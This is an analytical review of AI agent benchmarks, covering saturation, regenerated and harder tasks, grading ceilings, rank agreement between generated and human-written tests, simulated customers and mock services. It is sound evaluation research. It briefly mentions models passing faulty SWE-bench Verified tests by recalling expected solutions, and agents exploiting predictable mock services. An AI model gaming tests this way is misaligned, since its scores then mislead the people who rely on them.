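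Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of similar age. One example in the study, a series of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, had stayed unsaturated for years. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the third version, ARC-AGI-3, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, another benchmark in the study.

OpenAI calls both saturated, but in a different sense. If the next four models are far behind the leader, S stays low because the benchmark still separates the top five, even when it can no longer show any improvement in the leader. A benchmark needs both separation between models and room for the best model's score to rise, and S measures only separation.

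### New tasks are not always harder

Two benchmarks in the study are close to being regenerated, because their developers keep adding new questions to avoid leaks. Both are saturated by this measure, with an S of 0.99 for LiveBench and 0.77 for LiveCodeBench. The top five models on LiveBench scored within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. The square root doesn't explain the high S here, since using n instead still gives about 0.7.

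They still recommend regular updates and point to Dynabench, which collects new questions meant to stay difficult as models improve. Dynabench is not one of the 60, so the study offers no direct evidence that this works, but it is plausible because the questions are meant to get harder as well as newer.

An experiment by Keren and colleagues separates the effects of novelty and difficulty. They adapted TASTE, their method of building tasks from sequences of tool calls, to AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. They generated 50 new tasks, then made harder versions of them. Each agent attempted each set once.

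| Agent | 24 original tasks | 50 new tasks | The same 50, made harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

The new tasks were nearly saturated from the start. All four agents scored 84% to 86%, although DeepSeek-V3.1 had been far behind on the original tasks. Making the tasks harder lowered every score by at least 24 points but didn't clearly separate the agents. The largest gap between agents was 10 points, about one standard error with 50 tasks. In Akhtar and colleagues' terms, the benchmark went from near saturation to stagnation. A larger set of tasks might reveal differences that this one missed.

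### How harder tasks reset the scores

Keren and colleagues' main benchmark, τᶜ-Bench, is the extension of τ²-Bench described earlier, with longer solutions, less helpful customers and decoys. The table compares Gemini 3 Flash's single-attempt success rates on the corrected τ²-Bench and on τᶜ-Bench.

| Model playing the customer | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
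| GPT-5.2 | 82% → 56% | 87% → 55% | 94% → 61% |

Keren and colleagues summarize this as a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, which mixes two measures. The 0.28 is the chance that Gemini 3 Flash succeeds in all three attempts at an airline task, compared with 0.68 on the old tasks. On single attempts, the model's scores on τᶜ-Bench ranged from 34% to 61%. The fall is large on both measures and leaves plenty of room for better models to score higher.

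It is less clear that the new tasks separate models better. The next table shows the gap in points between the best and fifth-best agents on the old and new tasks.

| Model playing the customer | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (six agents) | 22 → 43 | 44 → 23 | 50 → 34 |
| GPT-5.2 (five agents) | 46 → 46 | 31 → 22 | 66 → 30 |

The gap grew in one case, stayed the same in another and shrank in four, partly because weak agents' scores had less room to fall. With Gemini as the customer, Qwen-32B fell only from 40% to 38% on the telecoms tasks. The agents also varied widely in ability, so the old tasks separated them easily even where the best one scored close to the maximum.

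Keren and colleagues are more interested in differences between strong models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 72% on the old airline tasks, but 34% and 64% on the new ones. A 30-point gap on 50 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the ranking may depend on which model plays the customer. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash on the new airline tasks by 49% to 34% when Gemini played the customer, but lost by 56% to 34% when GPT-5.2 did. On the old tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had won with both customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested only with Gemini as the customer, so its lead might also shrink or disappear with a different customer.

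#### Ability or ambiguity?

A task can be harder because it demands more skill or because it is unclear what the agent should do. TASTE deliberately makes customers vague, so its lower scores could reflect either.

In one retail task, Alice Vance asks the agent to cancel "my cable order". She has two orders containing cables, and if the agent asks which one she means, she insists on the most recent, which has already been processed. If the agent tries to cancel that order, she objects that it has shipped and says she wants to cancel the one that hasn't. The request is ambiguous, but a careful agent can resolve it by looking up both orders and seeing that only one is still pending.

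Several results suggest that most of the tasks are fair. Across all the agents and customers, at least one run succeeded on 49 of the 50 airline tasks and on 107 of the 114 tasks in each of the other domains. So at most 2% of the airline tasks and 6% of the others could be impossible, and even those passed Keren and colleagues' inspection. Success also depends on features unrelated to vagueness, since agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long reference solutions than on those with short ones. AppWorld has no customer, yet its harder versions still lowered scores by 29% to 41%.

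A task that somebody has solved can still depend on luck, though. Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent on the new airline tasks than on the old ones. On the old tasks, if it succeeded once, it had about an 80% chance of succeeding on two more attempts. On the new ones, that chance was 65% with one simulated customer and 50% with the other. Success may depend on how the customer words a reply, or the tasks may be at the limit of the agent's ability. If people consistently succeeded on the same tasks, ability would be the better explanation.

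The new scores also measure a somewhat different ability, so the fall from 94% to 61% doesn't mean that the old score was wrong. An agent that books flights well but gives in to pushy customers would score high on τ²-Bench and low on τᶜ-Bench.

### Ceilings below 100%

Faulty tasks put a limit on scores. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and the grader never passes them, a perfect agent scores 90%. Grading errors lower the limit further:

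ceiling = (1 − u) × sensitivity + u × (1 − specificity)

Here u is the share of impossible tasks. With u at 10% and the strict grader from the earlier example, which passes 80% of good runs and 5% of bad ones, a perfect agent would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 72.5%. Anyone who assumed a ceiling of 100% would think that the best agents still had much room to improve, so a flawed benchmark may never look saturated.

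Faulty tasks also matter more as agents improve. The table assumes that 10% of tasks are impossible and the grader makes no errors.

| Success rate on the valid tasks | Score | Share of failures due to impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

A benchmark whose faults hardly mattered when it was new can thus end up measuring little else.

Regeneration doesn't remove this limit, because a new batch from the same generator will probably contain about as many faulty tasks. Regeneration may even make the limit harder to exceed. Models have passed some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified by remembering the expected solution, which they can't do with new tasks.

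Better grading can raise the highest score achievable on a benchmark. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade some of the tests in its index of AI ability, and moved to a newer version of the banking tasks from τ³-Bench, the successor to τ²-Bench. Scores rose slightly, which the firm attributes to more robust grading. If so, some of the apparent room for improvement in the models was due to grading errors.

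Li and colleagues could estimate the highest attainable score on Auto-ClawEval from their existing results by taking the best score on each task from any of the 17 models and harnesses, then averaging these over the benchmark. At least that average must be attainable under the existing graders, unless some of the best scores were due to luck. An average of 95% would suggest that the low scores were mostly due to the agents, while at 65% the tasks that no agent did well on would need checking.

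### Can a generator test models better than itself?

To keep up with progress, a generator has to produce tasks that the best models fail, and someone has to verify that those tasks can be solved. If the generator can verify only the tasks it can solve, it can't produce a valid test for a much stronger model.

TASTE partly avoids this problem because it starts from a solution. Its verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, completed the tasks that entered the benchmark when given partial hints about the correct calls, but solved only 34% to 61% of them without hints. A model can therefore verify many tasks that it usually can't solve unaided.

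The hints let the generator produce harder tasks, but only up to a point, because the verifier can still reject the hardest valid ones. Solutions also had at most 15 tool calls. Keren and colleagues say they could raise this limit, but they haven't tested longer solutions. Until they do, a model that reliably handles 15 calls might be able to solve any task the generator produces.

ClawEnvKit has no such filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tasks in Auto-ClawEval and scored only 53.7% on them. Without solved runs, that score can't show whether the tasks were too hard for the model or faulty.

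A weak generator can also lower a stronger agent's score. If the generator gets a problem wrong, the grading rules will contain its mistake, and an agent that gets the answer right will lose marks. Harder tasks increase this risk because they are closer to the limit of the generator's ability.

### τ²-Bench and its successors in 2026

The telecoms part of τ²-Bench is saturated by any definition. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. This part has 114 tasks, so the 0.4-point gap is about half a task.

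Claude Fable 5 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* with only 79.9% at the end of October 2026, although it is much newer than the models at the top of the telecoms list. Faulty tasks may be the reason. Keren and colleagues compared the original 50 airline tasks with the corrected versions and classified eight of the originals as invalid. If OpenRouter uses the originals and agents can't pass those eight, the highest possible score is 84%, and Claude Fable 5 is close to it.

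A test that no longer separates the best models can still show when one of them isn't working properly. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many companies that host models, uses the benchmark to check those companies. It chose these tasks because capable models reliably do fairly well on them, so if the same model scores lower at one company than at another, the hosting is probably at fault.

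Benchmark developers have mostly responded to high scores by changing the kind of task. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the τ³-Bench banking tasks in its index with AutomationBench-AA. A benchmark can leave an index for many reasons, including cost, so this doesn't prove the banking tasks were saturated.

Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, has gone through several versions. The two leading models on version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, scored 34.4% and 33.8%, so about two-thirds of their attempts still failed. Its developers give each task its own version number so they can reuse results for unchanged tasks and rerun only the rest. Developers of a regenerated benchmark could similarly keep some old tasks in each new batch, which would help them compare scores across batches. Without shared tasks or an older model tested on both batches, a lower score could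 mean either a weaker agent or a harder batch.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has moved furthest from the original task. Its *Hyper-𝜏-bench* describes good customer service by an agent as "table stakes now" and tests whether an agent can build a customer-service agent. The developer agent gets a simulated company's records and can question a simulated client. It must work out the requirements and write the software, which Sierra then tests on customer conversations the developer agent has never seen. The best model working alone, Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of these tests, while an engineer who knew the business well and worked with a model of the same class passed 82.2%.

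The engineer's result shows that a score of at least 82.2% is possible, so most of the gap between the model's 23.9% and a perfect score is due to the model. Auto-ClawEval has no comparable human result. At up to two hours each, 50 of its tasks would take a person at most 100 hours to attempt, about half the estimated time people spent writing Claw-Eval.

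## Do scores on generated tasks agree with human-written tests and real use?

Even with sound graders, a thousand varied tasks and plenty of room for scores to rise, a benchmark can give a higher score to an agent that is worse at real work. To settle whether it does, someone would run the same agents on generated tasks, human-written tasks and real work, then compare the order of the agents and the gaps between them. This would test what Caban calls criterion validity, the correlation between a score and an outside measure of the ability. Nobody appears to have made this three-way comparison for Auto-ClawEval, but several studies have made parts of it for other benchmarks.

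The comparison has to look at individual agents, because matching averages can hide a reversal. Suppose three agents have these success rates:

| Agent | Real work | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 45% |

Test 1's average is exactly right, but anyone who relied on it would choose agent C, the worst of the three. Test 2's average is 25 points too low and it halves the gaps between agents, but it still ranks agent A first. Neither test shows whether agent A is reliable enough to work unsupervised, because that depends on its actual success rate of 80%, not its rank.

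### What ClawEnvKit's quality comparison measured

Li and colleagues also compared their generated tasks with Claw-Eval by having a language model rate the tasks themselves. They conclude that the generated tasks match or exceed human-written ones, because the ratings were slightly higher for coherence (0.59 against 0.51) and clarity (3.54 against 3.38). But the model couldn't see Claw-Eval's grading rules, so it had little basis for judging whether those rules captured each task's purpose, which is half of what the coherence rating covers.

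Claw-Eval's lower coherence score also conflicts with Li and colleagues' own reasoning. They describe mismatches between instruction and grading as "specific to automated generation" and say human authors naturally avoid them. If so, Claw-Eval should have scored higher. Its lower score probably reflects the missing rules. The judges in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* similarly marked down τ³-Bench for stating its expected outcomes briefly.

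The clarity ratings are fairer, because the judge needed only the instructions to assess clarity. But the difference is 0.16 points on a five-point scale, with no margin of error and no human ratings for comparison. Clear instructions may also be unrealistic. People often make vague requests, such as "sort out Thursday", and expect an assistant to work out what they mean, so a benchmark of complete, explicit requests could overrate an agent that handles vague ones badly.

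Both ratings come from reading the tasks, without running any agent on them. The two tests in the example above could have identical ratings for coherence and clarity, even though one ranks the agents correctly and the other ranks them in reverse order.

### Five models on both benchmarks

Li and colleagues don't report how their models scored on Claw-Eval, but Ye and colleagues tested five of the same models on its 161 general office tasks.

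| Model | Claw-Eval | Auto-ClawEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.3% (1st) | 53.7% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% (2nd) | 52.4% (3rd) |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% (3rd) | 58.8% (1st) |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 73.8% (4th) | 49.8% (4th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 71.8% (5th) | 49.4% (5th) |

GPT-5.4 moves from third to first, and the other four keep their order. Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the agreement between two rankings:

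ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The coefficient ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. GPT-5.4's ranks differ by two places and each Claude model's by one, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. That is encouraging, but two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least this well about 12% of the time.

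The reversal at the top may not mean much either. On Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 trails the two Claude models by only two or three points, and the March 2026 scores that Wizwand lists had it slightly ahead of Opus. The four models in that list rank in the same order on Auto-ClawEval.

Two very different sets of human-written tasks in Claw-Eval agreed with each other better than the generated tasks agreed with either. The five models ranked in exactly the same order on its office tasks as on its 38 dialogue tasks, in which the agent advises a simulated client on matters such as mortgages or labour law. However, these two sets shared a harness and settings with each other but not with Auto-ClawEval.

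Settings alone could have caused the reversal. Ye and colleagues gave every model its highest reasoning budget, the amount of text it may write while thinking. Raising the budget from low to high increased the share of office tasks passed in all three attempts by 23.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4. If the Claude models also depend heavily on long reasoning, Auto-ClawEval's limit of 4,096 tokens per response may have lowered their scores more than GPT-5.4's. The injected errors are a less likely cause, because Opus was affected least when Ye and colleagues tested three models with errors on up to 60% of calls.

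A controlled comparison would be cheap. Auto-ClawEval-Mini has one generated task for each of the 104 Claw-Eval tasks that guided it, so someone could run the same models on both sets with the same harness, limits and LLM judge. At the rates Li and colleagues estimate, running Claude Opus on the generated tasks would cost $10 to $30.

### Synthetic tests against existing ones

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of measures for comparing a synthetic dataset of agent tasks with the original dataset it imitates. Both datasets include reference tool calls or answers, and SynAE assesses three properties of the synthetic one.

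| Property | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do the reference calls and answers do what the instruction asks? | The share that an LLM judge accepts |
| Fidelity | Do the synthetic tasks resemble the originals? | The difference in how often each tool appears |
| Diversity | How varied are the synthetic tasks? | The Vendi score, an effective number of different tasks |

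The Vendi score measures how varied the tasks are. It is 1 if all the tasks are identical and equals the number of tasks if they have nothing in common. Making tasks more varied can also make them less like the originals. This happened when Wang and colleagues masked more of the words in the original instructions and had a model fill the gaps.

Two of the fidelity measures involve running agents. Task Difficulty Difference is the average absolute change in an agent's success rate between the original and synthetic tasks. Ranking Divergence, despite its name, is Spearman's ρ, so a high value means the rankings agree.

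In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used Nemotron Nano, a small NVIDIA model, to imitate T1, a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and ran three small agents on the generated conversations.

| Dataset | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T1 | 100% | 63.6% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic, temperature 0.1 | 100% | 56.4% | 64.4% |
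| Synthetic, temperature 0.5 | 100% | 32.0% | 29.7% |

At the lower temperature, the ranking stayed the same, but agent 3's lead over agent 2 shrank from 32 points to 8. At the higher temperature, the two agents swapped places and ρ fell to 0.5. The swap matters less than the loss of the gap, since only about two points separated the agents. Someone who used this second synthetic set would conclude that agents 2 and 3 were about equally good, even though agent 3 did far better on the original tasks.

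A correct ranking can also mean very little when there are only three agents, because a random ranking would be correct one time in six. Wang and colleagues made a version of T1 that repeated a single instruction sequence. Its instructions had a Vendi score of 1, the lowest possible, but it still ranked the agents correctly. A set of planning questions also ranked them correctly, even though the agents' success rates differed from the original rates by an average of 45.5 points.

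These results show that imitation can distort a comparison, but not how often it does so with strong models. The largest agent had eight billion parameters, and the agents worked from recorded conversations, so their mistakes didn't affect later turns. The original datasets were existing benchmarks, so the results compare tests with other tests rather than with real use.

#### IntellAgent and τ-bench

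*IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) generates customer-service tasks. It breaks a company's policy into rules and links those likely to come up in the same conversation. It then chooses a combination of rules by following the links at random, and writes a customer request and a database to match. To validate the tasks, Levi and Kadar correlated agents' scores on them with scores on the human-written τ-bench. This is closer to the right test than rating how the tasks read, because it shows whether agents that do well on one benchmark also do well on the other.

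*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* calls such correlations indirect evidence of quality, for good reason. When agents vary widely in ability, the correlation can be high even if the benchmark ranks the best ones in the wrong order. Suppose five agents score 30, 50, 80, 82 and 84 on a human-written test, and 28, 52, 84, 82 and 80 on a generated one. The correlation is 0.99, although the generated test reverses the order of the top three. This matters because people usually choose among the top few agents.

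Two benchmarks can also share a fault. IntellAgent and τ-bench both use a language model to play the customer, so an agent that happens to handle simulated customers well could score well on both. τ-bench is also a flawed standard of comparison, since an agent that did nothing scored 38% on its original airline tasks.

Generated tasks also differ from hand-written ones in content. In the IBM study, customers in the airline and retail tasks that the strongest models generated with IntellAgent broke an average of 1.5 to 2.3 policy rules per task, compared with 0.38 to 0.60 in the hand-written airline tasks of τ³-Bench. The generated tasks therefore put much more weight on knowing when to refuse, which could make them a better test of policy compliance but a worse guide to how agents handle everyday requests.

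### Simulated and real users

Simulated customers are a problem for hand-written benchmarks as much as for generated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks. When only the model playing the customer changed, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points, which is enough to reverse many of the gaps between leading models.

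Agents scored lower with the simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct this, because the error depends on the mix of tasks. The errors can cancel out in the average and still underrate an agent that is strongest on hard tasks.

Simulated customers represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE) least accurately. According to Caban's summary of the study, agents succeeded less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English, and the gap was wider among older speakers. A company could measure its agent's average success rate correctly and still not notice that the agent serves some customers badly.

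Part of the trouble is that simulated customers don't behave like real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found that they asked more questions and were more polite. They can also break the rules of the test by revealing information too early, inventing facts or ending the conversation too soon. These errors change the task but not necessarily the score, so *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent. It measures how well the user follows its instructions, which is easier to check than realism but doesn't guarantee it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests realism directly by replacing τ-bench's simulated users with people while keeping the agent and the grading the same.

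Agent rankings sometimes stay the same when a different model simulates the user. Ye and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as both the simulated client and the judge in Claw-Eval's dialogue tasks, which might have favoured Claude models. They reran three agents with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 in both roles, and Claude Opus 4.6 still came first each time. Its lead was 2.6 points with Claude or GPT-5.4 and 5.3 points with Gemini. On TASTE's airline tasks, however, the ranking of two agents depended on which model played the customer.

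Auto-ClawEval avoids the problem by giving the agent a single instruction and no one to talk to, so it can't test whether the agent asks good questions. In Claw-Eval's dialogues, the quality of the questions accounted for 76% of the variation in how consistently 13 models passed, while the number of rounds accounted for less than 1%. Some of that link may come from the scoring, which rewards good questions directly. Still, a model could do well on Auto-ClawEval and be poor at finding out what its user wants.

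### Benchmark gains and user ratings

If a generated test agrees with a human-written one, that is useful only so far as the human-written test agrees with real use. Two fairly good correlations don't guarantee a third. If r₁ is the correlation between generated and human-written tests, and r₂ the correlation between human-written tests and real work, the correlation between generated tests and real work can be as low as

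r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With both at 0.7, this is 0.49 − 0.51, or slightly below zero. With both at 0.9, it is 0.62.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied how benchmark scores relate to real use of OpenHands, an open-source programming agent. About 15,000 people used it for their own work in more than 36,000 sessions, and could rate it from one to five stars each time it stopped. The researchers randomly varied the model behind the agent, then compared the change in ratings with the change in score on seven human-written benchmarks, each matched to a similar kind of work. In the table, a positive figure means the second model did better.

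| Kind of work | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4: ratings | Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Fixing automated builds and tests | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing reported faults | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described faults | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
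| In-depth research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing programs from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude for four of the seven kinds of work. The largest disagreement was on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark but its user ratings were 17.9% lower. In each comparison of models, the model with the higher benchmark score also had the higher user ratings for only four kinds of work.

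Chen and colleagues place more emphasis on correlations. They report 0.66 for the first comparison and a negative correlation for the second, given as −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in the text. However, the seven rows of published figures give correlations of about 0.63 and +0.30, so the second should be positive. With only seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from zero, so all of these values are weak evidence. The disagreements in direction are better evidence, although some of them may also be due to chance. The researchers required only 35 ratings for each group. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars, the difference between two groups of 35 has a margin of error of roughly 14% of the average rating, which is larger than most of the changes in the second comparison.

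A benchmark measures whether the agent finished a well-specified task alone, whereas a user's rating may also reflect speed, explanations or how the agent responds to corrections. Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5 and sent finished code to their shared projects 16% less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as people giving up. About 5% of sessions had a rating, and most ratings came from users who wrote more messages. Satisfaction is therefore an imperfect measure of real success, but a benchmark that conflicts with it at least omits something users care about.

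### Are mock services close enough to real ones?

Auto-ClawEval's tests also differ from real use because its agents work with simulated services. Li and colleagues call these a "sufficient proxy" for real ones. Their main argument is that the simulated services have identical interfaces to the real ones, and that the interface determines which skills the agent needs, such as choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and recovering from errors.

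ClawEnvKit's simplified services make the premise doubtful, but even if the interfaces were identical, the skills an agent needs would depend on the data behind them. In the calendar task described earlier, the mailbox holds two emails and the directory six contacts, so the agent can read everything. A real mailbox may hold thousands of messages, a real directory may list several people named Anna, and search results may spread over many pages. The agent would call the same tools, but it would also have to search well and decide which Anna the user meant.

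Li and colleagues offer two supporting arguments, but neither bears on realism. They found no false rejections in 52 runs, which concerns the grader. They also found similar scores on the large and small versions of the benchmark, but both versions use the same mock services.

Li and colleagues call mock services the "most significant gap" between ClawEnvKit and real use. Mock services are always available and respond predictably, and they concede that an agent that has learned to exploit this may fail on real services. They add that the mock services lack sign-in procedures, rate limits that depend on the user's subscription, interfaces that change between versions, and replies that depend on outside events. They argue that sign-in and changing interfaces don't affect the core skills. This is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure only those skills, but much less so if a user wants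 to know whether the agent will get the work done, because an agent that can't renew an expired login can't send the email.

The injected errors add some of the disorder that the tasks otherwise lack. Of the affected calls, 35% return a rate-limit error, 35% return a server error, and 30% succeed after a delay of two to four seconds. All of these problems are temporary, so retrying usually works. Every model and harness had a robustness score of 100.0%, so this part of the test did not distinguish between them. An expired login or a renamed parameter would require the agent to work out what was wrong and change its approach.

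About 50 of the 1,040 tasks are supposed to go beyond simulation by having the agent fetch live web pages. But Li and colleagues write that every task runs in a container with no internet access, and that the services run inside that container. Unless they made an exception for these tasks, an agent can't fetch the pages, and about 5% of the benchmark is partly or wholly impossible.

Mock services can also make agents look worse than they are, as the runs that failed over parameter names suggest. The net effect could be to raise or lower scores, and it could differ between models.

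Li and colleagues suggest running some tasks in live test accounts. If someone created 50 such accounts with the same emails and events as the mock versions, the difference between each agent's success rates on the live and mock accounts would show how much the simulated software affects scores. Repeating the test after filling the live accounts with years of ordinary correspondence would then show how much the tidy data affects them.

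## What changes when users order their own test environments?

A benchmark can also be a poor guide because it doesn't test the work a user needs done. Auto-ClawEval has 24 categories, but most people want an agent for a few particular jobs, some of which no public benchmark covers. With on-demand evaluation, a user describes an ability or workflow and receives a newly generated test of it.

### From a request to a test

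Suppose a theatre hires out costumes and wants to know whether an agent could handle emails from customers who want to keep a costume longer. The agent should extend the hire unless someone else has reserved the costume, then reply to the customer.

ClawEnvKit's parser would break this request into actions (read the emails, extend a hire, send a reply), objects (customers, costumes and reservations) and a constraint (don't extend the hire of a reserved costume). ClawEnvKit's library contains an email service but no register of costume hires, so the generator would design a register service, with operations such as listing and extending hires. The system would then test the new service and prompt the user to confirm or adjust it.

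The generator then writes several tasks with different customers and dates, and runs its usual checks on them. At Auto-ClawEval's average rates, ten tasks would take about ten minutes and cost less than a dollar, plus the cost of creating the register.

The user confirms the service, but Li and colleagues describe no step at which the user approves the grading rules. They present the absence of manual rule-writing as an advantage, but it could be a problem for the theatre. ClawEnvKit's safety rules can forbid a tool altogether, but they can't forbid extending one particular hire. The LLM judge would probably have to enforce that constraint, so an agent that gave away a reserved costume might lose a few marks instead of its whole score. The theatre's staff would probably notice this weakness if they read the rules.

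Li and colleagues demonstrate on-demand generation with an example but report no study of the quality of user-ordered tests. It is unknown how often such requests succeed or whether the grades agree with users' own judgment. Auto-ClawEval's results offer little evidence on either question, because its tasks came from one-line requests and used services people had already built. A detailed request gives the coverage check more to compare, but a newly generated service can introduce faults.

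### Systems that automate other parts of the job

#### Choosing existing benchmarks

*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for existing tests instead of writing new ones. It first searches a library of 77 benchmarks that its developers know will run, then a large public collection if too few match. The user can change the selection. The system then downloads the data and selects which part to use and how to score the answers.

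In a test of 100 requests with no manual corrections, One-Eval found at least one candidate benchmark for 99, set up the data correctly for 85, and produced a full plan, including the scoring method, for 84. Each trial ended before any model was run, so the 84% covers only whether a plan was ready to run, not whether its benchmarks suited the request. When a user asked for broad general knowledge and some light reasoning, for example, the plan included MATH-500, on which the leading models score too close to perfect to tell apart.

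One-Eval records the dataset and settings it used, so users can compare their scores with other people's on the same benchmarks. But it can't help the theatre, because nobody has published a benchmark of costume hire.

#### Writing the evaluation

In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) start with an existing agent. Their system, EvalAgent, reads the agent's code and records of its runs, then plans what to measure. It writes test cases, adds software to the agent to record its actions, and runs the agent on the cases. It then writes and runs the grading code and reports the results. At each stage it loads "skills", which are packages of instructions, code templates and up-to-date software documentation.

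The researchers tested the planning and grading stages on 20 agents, with one general and one specific request per agent. An evaluation succeeded if its code ran the first time and gave meaningful results, so one that scored every run zero would fail. The table shows the success rates over the 40 requests, by the Claude model that wrote the evaluation.

| Method | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
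| A single prompt | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Coding agent that sees only the source code | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Coding agent that also sees records of runs | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| The same, with a planning stage | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent: the same, with planning and skills | 62.5% | 65.0% |

The last two rows show that the skills more than doubled the success rate with Sonnet. EvalAgent's lead over the agent that saw only source code was only two evaluations out of 40. Zhou and colleagues explain that some of that agent's evaluations ran on stand-in data instead of the tested agent's real behaviour. By their own definition, these evaluations are failures, so the 60% is probably too high.

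Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet came from one default setting in a software library. Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise the success rate to 87.5%. An evaluation that runs but measures the wrong thing is more dangerous than a crash, which a user would at least notice. One of the other methods graded a trip planner by searching its answers for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. This kind of word counting appeared in 35% to 75% of the other methods' evaluations, compared with 20% of EvalAgent's.

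Three experts compared EvalAgent's work with that of the planning agent without skills, and preferred EvalAgent's in 79.5% of cases. They judged the plans, measures and code, but didn't themselves grade the agents' runs. The study therefore shows how often an automatically written evaluation works as software, but not how often its results are correct.

#### Changing the environment over time

The tools people use also change, which can make a test outdated. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system that creates successive versions of an environment. It represents the environment as a graph. Each point is a piece of data, such as an order number, and each link is either a relation between two points or a tool that leads from one to the other. ProEvolve changes the graph, then updates the tools and data to match.

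The researchers started with a simulated online shop with 51 tools. Each sequence of versions first adds an ability, such as paying by instalments, then adds shortcuts for jobs that used to take several calls, and finally removes some tools. They report 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 tasks, and 20 versions of an airline with 300 tasks.

They also report that 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions were free of defects, meaning that no failed software test pointed to a fault in the tools' code. The airline figure equals 13 out of 15 and can't be a share of all 20 versions, so the researchers may have left out the unchanged original at the start of each of the five sequences. On the same basis, the shop figure would be 144 out of 150. Tasks can still be flawed when the tools work, and the researchers relied on a language model's ratings to judge the quality of the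 tasks.

Linked versions can show how an agent copes with a particular change. GPT-5 completed 56% of the steps in tasks from the original shop and 45% after some tools were removed. Its average number of tool calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6, which the researchers attribute to GPT-5 repeatedly trying to use tools that no longer worked. However, ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version, so part of the difference could come from the tasks. Running the same tasks in both versions, where still possible, would give a cleaner comparison.

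#### Generating tasks in the place where an agent will work

For a household robot, the relevant environment is a particular home. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tasks from a given set of rooms without adding any objects. A simulated agent wanders through the rooms and records images and the names and positions of objects. Fixed rules turn these records into tasks such as counting objects, while a language model writes navigation instructions. The agent collects more data as it follows these instructions, and the system uses that data to generate more tasks. The system can also recombine parts of tasks, for example by changing a task from finding an object by name to finding it from a picture.

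Ten simulated scenes yielded 87,876 tasks in two rounds. People checked a random tenth of the 848 test tasks and judged every task in that sample valid. A sample of about 85 tasks could easily miss a fault that affects 2% or 3% of the test set.

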